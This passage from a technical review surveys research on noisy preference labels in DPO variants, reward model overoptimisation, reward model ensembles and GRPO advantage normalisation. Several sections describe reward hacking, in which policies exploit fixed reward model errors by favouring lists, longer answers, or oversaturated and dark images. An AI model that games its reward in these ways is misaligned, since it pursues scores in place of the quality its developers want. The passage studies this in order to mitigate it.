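The corrected share exceeds 1 whenever q is greater than 1 − ε, which happens when the labels on some kind of prompt agree more than the assumed flip rate allows. Developers who choose a high rate to be safe will cause this on their best data. With the annotators who like length, the correction makes the error worse, because it amplifies the majority preference even when the majority is wrong. Where the shorter answer is better, 40% of the labels favour it, and correcting for the average flip rate of 32.5% lowers this to 21%.

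A separate rate for each prompt would solve the problem in the table, since rDPO would then recover 0.9 in both columns. But a developer would have to know which prompts are ambiguous, and Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest that reward models are poor at identifying them. The developer would also need to know that the disagreement comes from mistakes rather than differing tastes.

### Reversing labels on purpose

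The first experiments date from 2024 and used models that were small or have since been superseded. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to turn the first 20 tokens of IMDb film reviews into positive reviews. The model wrote four continuations of each opening, which makes six possible pairs. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and the higher-scoring one in each pair was treated as the correct choice. The researchers dropped pairs whose scores were close, kept 10,000 for training, and reversed each label with a probability of 40%.

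| Training steps | DPO, clean labels | DPO | cDPO | IPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

The numbers are average classifier scores, where 1 is positive. At the end, individual scores under DPO had a standard deviation of 0.32, which is about what would result if 88% of the reviews were clearly positive and the rest clearly negative. Under rDPO, nearly all reviews were positive.

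Memorised labels are unlikely to have caused DPO's dip at 400 steps. Each step used 16 pairs, so by then the policy had trained on 6,400 of the 10,000 pairs, once each.

The final scores are roughly in the order that the best margins predict. The classifier's preferences are certain, so 60% of the recorded labels favour the better review. The best margin is then 0.41 for DPO, 0.10 for IPO and 0.08 for cDPO, if cDPO assumes the true flip rate. rDPO restores the certainty of the clean labels, so it has no finite optimum. An extreme policy does well on this task because a review can hardly be too positive for the classifier. Some of rDPO's advantage may therefore come from moving the policy further rather than from correcting the labels, and a run of ordinary DPO with a smaller β would help to separate the two explanations. The experiment also meets all of rDPO's assumptions, since the flips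 were independent, equally likely on every pair, and at a rate the researchers knew.

In a second experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues used the Anthropic dialogue data without adding flips. The true flip rate was unknown, so they tried four values and found that 10% gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. With Llama 2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. With GPT-2 the figures were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. The gains from rDPO are smaller here than in the film reviews. Comparing the best of four rDPO settings with plain DPO also favours rDPO somewhat.

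*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* used labels that state how strong a preference is. A large Google model, PaLM 2-L, compared pairs of step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film, and its probability of choosing the first plan became a soft label p̂. A smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, trained on about 60,000 such pairs. The paper's own method, GDPO, multiplies the margin by 2p̂ − 1 before computing the loss:

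L_GDPO = −log σ((2p̂ − 1) m)

A pair with a soft label of 0.95 keeps 90% of its margin in this formula, and one with a label of 0.55 keeps only 10%, so its gradient is small. An exact tie has no influence, whereas in cDPO, with p̂ in place of 1 − ε, a tie pulls the odds between the two answers back towards those under the reference policy. GDPO still has no finite optimum for any label above 0.5, and a weak preference only makes the margin grow towards infinity more slowly.

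The researchers then reversed some of the labels. PaLM 2-L also judged the results, and the table shows how often it preferred the trained policy's plan to one of its own:

| Labels reversed | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

DPO's win rate fell 3.4 points between 10% and 30%. The test set has 861 prompts and each setting was run once, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the fall is a little under two standard errors of the difference. DPO's figure at 30% is also somewhat doubtful, because it matches the result for a different policy, Gemma-7B trained without added flips, to two decimal places on both of the paper's measures. One of cDPO's results at 30%, from a variant not in this table, matches another Gemma-7B entry in the same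 way, so both may be copying errors. The decline up to 20% doesn't depend on either figure, but it is only 1.6 points.

cDPO did worst at every flip rate, including zero, although it was the best of the three on average at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. The paper explains this as a mismatch of aims. cDPO fits the distribution of preferences faithfully and then stops, while the test takes the single most probable plan from each policy and asks whether it is good. A policy that has moved too far in the right direction does well on such a test. When the researchers trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together, where the labels pull in different directions, cDPO did slightly better than DPO, with win rates of 72.7% against 71.6% on helpfulness and 72.4% against 70.3% on harmlessness.

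### Flipped labels in safety training

Liu and colleagues ran a newer comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators marked the safer of two answers. They reversed up to 30% of about 26,900 training labels and trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open language model, for one pass over the data. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the trained model's answer was safer than the dataset's preferred answer, and a separate safety classifier counted unsafe answers.

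| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe answers, no flips | Unsafe answers, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 42.2% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

rDPO did not repeat the near-perfect recovery it achieved on film reviews. With 30% of labels flipped, its win rate was 1.1 points above DPO's, a difference that could be due to chance with 2,989 test prompts, although it also produced somewhat fewer unsafe answers. The researchers used the settings recommended in the original papers for the older methods, so rDPO's assumed flip rate may not have matched the real one.

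Liu and colleagues' own method, CompassDPO, drops the single rate. After the first 30% of training, it looks for pairs whose label contradicts the policy's current margin and mixes in some of the loss for the opposite label:

(1 − v) L(w, l) + v L(l, w)

This is the cDPO formula with a different v for each pair. Most pairs have v = 0, and the average v over a batch cannot exceed 0.3. If the margin is −2.2, the ordinary gradient weight is 0.9. A v of 0.5 reduces it to 0.4, and a v of 1 reduces it to −0.1, so the pair weakly trains the policy against its recorded label. A second step takes the pairs with the top 30% of losses in the batch and lowers the highest losses part of the way to the 30% cutoff. Dr.DPO, the strongest of the older methods, also aims to make training less sensitive to pairs with high losses.

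CompassDPO uses the policy's own ranking of the two answers as evidence about whether a label is right, which helps only if those rankings are already mostly correct. When the researchers skipped the waiting period, performance fell noticeably. A label that contradicts the policy's ranking may also be a correct one that the policy hasn't learned yet. In a test on another model, removing the high-loss pairs made answers slightly safer, but the policy did worse on tests of knowledge and conversation and refused more harmless requests. Many of the high-loss labels must therefore have been useful.

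CompassDPO had a higher win rate than DPO at every flip rate, but the table doesn't clearly show that it resists flips better. Its win rate fell by 4.8 points between 0% and 30%, twice as much as DPO's, and its lead was largest with no added flips. The original labels may contain enough mistakes for the method to help without added ones. It may also learn more from a single pass. The base model had a win rate of 40.2% before preference training, so DPO had gained only 4 points from the original labels and had little improvement to lose.

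### Why the measured sensitivities differ

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports far greater sensitivity to noise than either of these flip tests found. In its experiments on summaries and dialogue, raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower the win rate by 30 points. On the everyday plans, DPO lost less than 4 points when the noise rate rose three times as much.

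Win rates depend heavily on the opponent. In the experiment on everyday plans without added flips, DPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L was 7 points higher than cDPO's (83.2% compared with 76.0%). Against plans from GPT-4, the same two policies differed by 31 points (66.2% compared with 35.7%). A small drop in quality can turn many narrow wins into losses when a policy's answers are about as good as its opponent's, but most wins remain when its answers are much better.

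A loss in points also means little unless it is compared with the gain from training. Reversing 30% of the labels removed about 10% of DPO's benefit for everyday plans and about 60% in safety training, even though the win rate fell by more points for the plans (3.6, against 2.4 in safety training). DPO had gained 35 points over the starting model for the plans but only 4 in safety training. Measured by the reduction in unsafe answers, safety training lost about 74% of its benefit.

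Added noise also does more harm when the labels are already noisy. Raising the flip rate from 0% to 10% multiplies the number of labels needed by 1.6, while raising it from 30% to 40% multiplies it by 4. Experimenters usually know how many labels they reversed, but not how many were already wrong. If 20% of the labels in a human dataset are wrong, reversing 30% at random produces a flip rate of 38%, because some reversals correct a mistake. For the everyday plans, the same model produced the labels and judged the results, so the labels were almost free of error by the standard of the test. That experiment also used the judge to choose among saved versions of each policy, which can hide damage that appears late in training.

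The two flip tests and the film-review experiment reversed labels at the same rate on every kind of prompt, but the same number of mistakes can be spread unevenly. With a flip rate of 20% on all prompts, developers need 2.8 times as many labels as they would without mistakes. If the mistakes all fall on the ambiguous half of the prompts, the flip rate there is 40% and that half needs 25 times as many labels, while the clear half needs no extra labels. A test made up of clear prompts would then show no damage.

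## Optimising a policy against a reward model trained on noisy labels

When developers train a separate reward model, wrong labels affect the policy indirectly, through errors in the reward model's scores. Any method that favours high-scoring answers then favours answers whose scores are too high, even if the reward model's scores are too low just as often.

Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer is then the one with the highest error, so its reward is too high by about 1.77 points on average, even though it is no better than the others. This average rises to 2.34 with 64 answers and 3.24 with 1,000.

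If the answers differ in true value, part of the top answer's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive how large this part is when true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero:

expected true value above average = signal share × reward above average

For the best of 16 answers and an error variance of 1, this gives:

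| Variance of true values | Signal share | Top reward above average | Real gain | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.95 | 3.16 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.97 | 0.39 | 1.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |

Errors of this kind make selection less effective, but stronger selection can't make the chosen answers worse. Gao and colleagues point out that a fall in quality must therefore have another cause, such as errors that are larger for unusual answers.

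### Fixed errors and fresh noise

Errors would average out over a long training run if the evaluator made new, independent errors each time. Suppose two answers are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 scores for each answer, the gap between their averages has a standard deviation of only 0.014. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, a gap of that size changes the odds between the two answers by about 15%.

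A reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it, so its errors repeat. If it overrates one of two answers by 1 point, it does so every time it scores that answer. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, this error multiplies the odds of that answer under the optimal policy by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A policy rarely writes the same text twice, but the reward model scores new answers by features they share with old ones. If it overrates numbered lists on many prompts, further training produces more lists.

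Reusing the same labels barely improves the reward model. Gao and colleagues trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons and measured their loss on held-out pairs, where guessing gives 0.693. One pass gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

### The overoptimisation curves

To measure when training starts to do harm, researchers need the true value of many thousands of answers, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project, whose scores count as the truth within the experiment. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the labels contained no errors by the gold model's standard. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion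 parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one.

The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one the small reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the policy in small steps. Both methods move the distribution of answers away from the reference policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

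The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's own score went on rising. This is overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the average gold reward R, measured from the reference policy's level:

best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

The number a describes the early gain and b the later loss, and each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b). To take invented values, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 sampled answers. If b is 0.4 instead, it peaks at only 0.63 with about 12 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

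Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their scores stayed useful for longer during optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although this result may depend on the experimental settings.

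Overoptimisation occurred here without any wrong labels, so label noise can't be its only cause. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn from answers of ordinary length that longer answers are better, and then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

The gold reward is also flawed. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a reward model with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest out of 10 answers. Out of 100, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, at 0.90, while the gold reward scored that sentence at −0.34. Out of 30,000, its highest-scoring answer was a description of a pothole. The gold reward scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48, although a sponge is the usual solution. The curves therefore measure how far a small reward model departs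 from a large one and don't account for the large one's mistakes.

Since overoptimisation comes from errors that stay fixed during training, developers can try to replace those errors by training a new reward model on fresh labels partway through. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance d into k stages, with a new reward model for each, would add b d log k to the final gold reward. The calculation assumes that a and b are the same in every stage and that the stage distances sum to d. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes later experiments by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining slowed overoptimisation, but with smaller gains in each successive round.

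### Reversing a quarter of the labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with open models and added wrong labels. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model had 7 billion, and most of the reward models trained on its labels had 44 million. The gold reward model labelled answers to about 46,000 prompts, and the researchers made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels wrong. Two annotators making independent mistakes at this rate would agree on 62.5% of pairs, within the 60–75% that the paper cites for human annotators.

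The researchers had difficulty producing any overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling when the labels were clean, even with 12,500 answers per prompt, but it appeared clearly with noisy labels. Label noise therefore made the selected answers worse, and the harm grew as more answers were sampled per prompt.

Validation loss was a poor predictor of overoptimisation. Five reward models trained on the same clean data had slightly different losses on held-out pairs. Optimising a policy against the one with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while optimising against others with lower losses did.

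Coste and colleagues then combined the five models into an ensemble and tried three objectives: the mean of the five scores, the lowest score (the worst case), and the mean minus λ times the variance. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. This example uses invented scores and a λ of 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |
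| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

B has a higher mean than A because of one extreme score, but A ranks higher on the other two objectives. C ranks highest on all three, whether or not the five models' scores for it are accurate.

The five models differed only in the random starting weights of their scoring heads and the order of the examples. They shared the same data, including its wrong labels, so they could all learn the same mistake without disagreeing, as Banerjee and colleagues' ten models could from their own shared data.

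### Gold scores with and without noise

In best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average for single reward models. Percentages of a reward depend on where its scale begins, so win rates are easier to interpret. In the conference version of the paper (2024), Coste and colleagues report how often the gold reward preferred the ensemble's answer to a single reward model's:

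| Objective | Best-of-n, clean | Best-of-n, 25% noise | PPO, clean | PPO, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54.9% | 57.8% | 58.1% | 60.2% |
| Worst case | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Mean minus penalty | 57.2% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 63.0% |

The advantage over single models is larger with noisy labels in every row. Most of it comes from averaging five models. Under PPO with noise, the mean objective's win rate is 10.2 points above 50%, and the variance penalty adds another 2.8 points. However, each method used its own best KL penalty, and with noisy labels the best penalty for the mean objective was ten times as strong as for the others (0.1 compared with 0.01).

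The penalty mattered more in some other settings. With noisy labels and reward models of only 7 million parameters, PPO on the mean won 50.8% of comparisons, hardly better than a single model, and PPO with the penalty won 59.0%. With 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 56.2% and 63.1%. In best-of-n sampling at that size, the mean alone won 72.3%, and the penalty raised this only to 73.8%.

In best-of-n sampling with noisy labels, optimising the mean objective still led to overoptimisation, while optimising the worst case or using the variance penalty did not. Under PPO, neither of these two methods prevented overoptimisation on its own, but each did when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. In a 2026 experiment, however, the variance penalty was little better than plain PPO.

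Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance of the five models' scores during PPO. Under the mean objective with clean labels, the variance almost tripled. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew to about 2.5 times its initial value. Under the variance penalty (λ = 0.1) with noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%. The rise under the mean objective suggests that the policy was moving towards answers the models had little basis for agreeing on. The small rise under the penalty is weaker evidence about the answers, because the penalty directly trains the policy to keep the variance low, and only the gold scores can show whether the answers were better.

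### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how reliable agreement within an ensemble of reward models is. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model as a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models at each size. Unlike the two earlier experiments, theirs used real human preferences for two of its three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant.

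The 25 models for a task were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, but their scores differed once the researchers used one of them to select answers. Among the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, the summaries that the selecting model scored highest out of 64 had an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a summary picked at random. The same summaries averaged 2.35 when scored by models with different pretraining, so by that measure the selecting model had overrated them by 0.53. They averaged 2.63 when scored by models that shared its pretraining, which revealed only 0.25 of the overrating, less than half.

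An ensemble of separately pretrained reward models should therefore catch more errors, and it did. When the reward was used to select the best of 64 summaries, a larger T5 model acting as evaluator preferred the selected summary to an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of five models that shared pretraining, and 90.0% with the mean of five pretrained separately. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, a more conservative objective, lowered the last figure slightly to 89.5%.

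The ensembles postponed overoptimisation without preventing it. These are the larger evaluator's scores for assistants trained by PPO against the smallest reward models, again using the mean:

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Ensemble, shared pretraining | Ensemble, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

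A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point. The single model's score was already falling at a penalty of 0.05, and both ensembles' scores had fallen by the time the penalty was reduced to 0.025. The evaluator had learned from the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have missed errors it shared with them. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen this data, as the judge, they found more overoptimisation.

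All the ensemble members made some of the same mistakes. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, whether preferred or rejected. After training, lists made up roughly half of the answers from policies trained on three of the individual models, and from the policy trained on the separately pretrained ensemble. Summaries from policies trained with an ensemble doubled in length. On the third task, where the reward measured only whether a summary was consistent with its source, summaries became short and left out numbers. Because the members' scores agreed, as with answer C, neither using the worst case nor penalising variance would have discouraged these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty for examples far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

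Most developers can't afford separate pretraining, so later researchers have looked for less expensive ways to make the models in an ensemble differ. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles built with LoRA, which trains small additions to a frozen model's weights, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with separate linear heads. Banerjee and colleagues' ten models had separate linear heads.

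### The experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward

The models in all three experiments are small by current standards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and asked how high the gold reward could peak.

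Their theory applies the arithmetic of selection to true values. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M answers. If a share p of all answers suits a given prompt, the data offer information about roughly 2pM suitable ones, and the policy can do no better than choose the best of these. The KL divergence K limits the choice as well. If true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, then

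gain ≤ s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. √(log M) rises from 2.53 to 3.55 as the number of comparisons grows from 600 to 300,000. Doubling the data again would add about a tenth as much as that 500-fold increase. The theory also implies that ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3, which in best-of-n sampling means choosing from roughly ten times as many answers.

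For the noisy runs, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability and kept it fixed. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The theory predicts the same slow growth as with clean labels, but only once there are enough comparisons for the noise to average out. Such noise mostly affects pairs with similar gold scores, where the worse answer is only slightly worse, so it may do less harm than reversing a third of all labels regardless of the gap in scores.

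With clean labels and the smallest reward models, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak best-of-n gains, and log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, the figures were 95.1% and 95.4%. These results are too close to show which formula is better, but they rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which fitted much worse. For larger reward models with clean labels, √(log M) did better in the tests.

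Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one. They also used one reward model at a time, so they updated the curves of Gao and colleagues but did not retest ensembles. For policies trained directly on preference pairs, as in DPO, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites an earlier result that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. Such policies can overoptimise before training completes one pass through the data, according to the 2026 survey.

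## Giving every prompt equal weight in group-based reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning algorithms do not apply an evaluator's scores to the policy directly. They first convert each score into an advantage, the number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of an answer. PPO usually needs a second trained model for this, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO avoids that expense by sampling a group of answers to one prompt and comparing their rewards with each other:

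A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers get rewards of 5, 5, 1 and 1. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the first two answers and lowers it for the other two. If the rewards are 3.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 2.5 instead, the standard deviation and the differences from the mean are both a quarter as large, so the advantages are the same.

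This happens with any rewards, because the squared advantages of a group of G answers always add up to the same number:

Σ A² = Σ (r − mean)² / variance = G

Every prompt whose rewards differ at all therefore gets the same total weight. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Developers can't control the weight by rescaling the reward. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received an extra reward at strengths covering a tenfold range. The resulting advantages showed no trend, and training collapsed at every strength.

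The exception is a group whose rewards are all equal. The formula would then divide zero by zero, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, follow the usual practice of setting the advantages to zero. Four rewards of 7 thus have no effect on the policy. Rewards of 7.001, 7, 7 and 7 produce advantages of 1.73 and three times −0.58, exactly as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would. (A single extreme score also increases the divisor and so compresses the differences between the other answers.)

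### Two prompts with the same error

Equal weight would do little harm if all prompts had the same signal share. But two prompts could each have a reward error variance of 0.25, while the true values of their answers have a large spread (standard deviation) for the first prompt and almost none for the second.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true values | 4 | 0.01 |
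| Variance of rewards | 4.25 | 0.26 |
| Signal share | 94% | 4% |
| Spread without division | 2.06 | 0.51 |
| Spread after division | 1 | 1 |
| Spread from error alone, without division | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spread from error alone, after division | 0.24 | 0.98 |

The division raises the second prompt's influence on the policy from about a quarter of the first prompt's to the same level. If half of the prompts are of each kind, it also raises the share of the summed squared advantages due to error from 11% to 51%, although the evaluator's accuracy is unchanged.

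*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things equal, the division makes the minimum noise in a prompt's update inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. By that formula, the minimum is 16 times as high for the second prompt as for the first.

Dropping the division reduces the second prompt's influence on the policy but does not make its rewards any more accurate. Error still makes up 96% of their variance, and the policy still trains on rewards with a spread of 0.51, although the true values of the answers have a spread of only 0.1.

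Open-ended prompts often resemble the second prompt, because a policy tends to write many similar answers to them. Suppose a policy is asked to name a colour of the rainbow and answers "red", "green" and "violet", which a reward model scores 8.0, 7.8 and 7.5. The advantages are 1.14, 0.16 and −1.30, so training makes "violet" less likely. A worse reward model that scores the answers 9.0, 8.2 and 6.5 produces similar advantages of 1.06, 0.29 and −1.34. Scoring equally good answers nearly alike, as the Ties test requires, barely helps, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. A reward model's errors repeat throughout training, so a slight preference for "red" pushes the policy towards "red" every time, about as strongly as a large preference would.

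### Leaving the division out

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed dropping the division by the standard deviation for a different reason. In their mathematics tasks, a program can check the answers, and rewards are 1 or 0. If a share p of the answers is correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half are correct and 0.33 when one in eight is. Dividing by it gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. They note that reinforcement learning commonly divides by a standard deviation, but usually one computed over a whole batch, which does not change the relative weights of the questions.

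Their method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also removes GRPO's division by answer length, which had penalised long wrong answers less per token than short ones. The main benefit they report is that wrong answers stop growing longer while accuracy holds up. This probably comes more from the length change, but Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, so the effect of dropping the standard deviation can't be isolated. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, add that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation is exactly the size of a prompt's update. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves it in place, and a third popular method, DAPO, discards the groups where it is zero.

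Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to noisy scores in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They write the reward as true value plus noise, r = f + e, and conclude that division helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together. To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 real chatbot requests, sampling eight answers to each and scoring them with the reward model Athene-RM-8B.

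They compared the quality score alone with two rewards that multiplied it by a measure of how much an answer differed from the rest of its group. One used four-word sequences to measure the difference, and the other used meaning. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, and the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, which samples several answers to each prompt.

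| Reward | Win rate, divided | Win rate, not divided | Distinct answers, divided | Distinct answers, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% | 52.6% | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 2.79 | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 3.35 | 5.49 |

Dropping the division raised the win rate by 3.5 to 5.3 points in all three comparisons. On creative writing prompts from another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the win rate rose by about 7 points in the first two comparisons and fell by 0.9 in the third, though each figure is uncertain by roughly 3 to 4 points either way. Li and colleagues trained one model per setting, so the consistency across rewards is better evidence than any single gain.

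The division accounts for little of the loss of variety under ordinary GRPO. Before training, the model gave 5.28 distinct answers. Training on quality alone reduced this to 2.08, and leaving out the division recovered only 0.20 of the 3.20 lost. The division mattered far more when the reward also favoured answers with different meanings.

Removing the division also changes the average size of the updates relative to the KL penalty, which could explain some of the gain in win rate. Dividing all rewards by a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch would have been a useful control, because it would keep the average update size roughly constant while letting prompts differ in weight.

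*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for open-ended requests with graded scores. It compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After division by the group's standard deviation, the best answer has an advantage of 1.22 in both groups. In the paper's test run, the policy improved faster and reached a higher peak without this division.

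The effect seems to be small where a program checks the answers. Li and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation made little difference in mathematics. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Two Dr. GRPO runs reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. Their average was about 1 point higher than standard GRPO, which is less than the 1.5-point difference between the two runs.

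### Tiny differences between images

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image generators with GRPO against reward models that score one picture at a time. Pictures sampled for the same prompt often look alike and get nearly identical scores. Dividing by the small standard deviation of these scores turns trivial gaps into large advantages, which they call "illusory". The scores kept rising while the pictures got worse. One reward model drove the generator towards oversaturated colours, and another towards unnaturally dark images.

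The reward models would prefer dark or saturated pictures even without the division, but the division increases the pressure towards them late in training. As the pictures in a group become more alike, their scores move closer together. The updates would then shrink, but the division keeps them at full size as long as the scores differ at all.

Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of pictures in a group, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They report less reward hacking and an overall improvement of 5.84% on a benchmark they built.

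Wang and colleagues still divide by the standard deviation, however, and using win rates does not reduce the weight of a prompt whose pictures are equally good. If four pictures form a clear ranking, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their advantages range from 1.34 to −1.34, whether the best picture is far better than the worst or barely distinguishable from it. The method helps if comparisons are more reliable than differences between separate scores, which they argue is true of similar pictures. If the pictures are equally good, forced comparisons still rank them.

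### A judge trained without the division

In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026), Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues at the company Gnani.AI describe how they trained a judge for Indian languages. The judge reads two answers, scores each for helpfulness and names the better one. During training it earned 4 points for naming the right one, minus small penalties if its scores were too high or too low.

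In 78% of groups, all the judge's sampled verdicts named the same answer, so either all or none of them earned the 4 points for a correct verdict, and only the small penalties differed. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would have scaled these differences up to the size of the difference between a right and a wrong verdict, so the team only subtracted the mean.

In another experiment, the team trained the language model itself. They kept the division but treated any standard deviation below 0.05 as 0.05, so a group with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets advantages with a spread of 0.2 instead of 1. The report shows that developers take the problem seriously, but it does not compare either choice with standard GRPO, so it does not show how much the remedies help.

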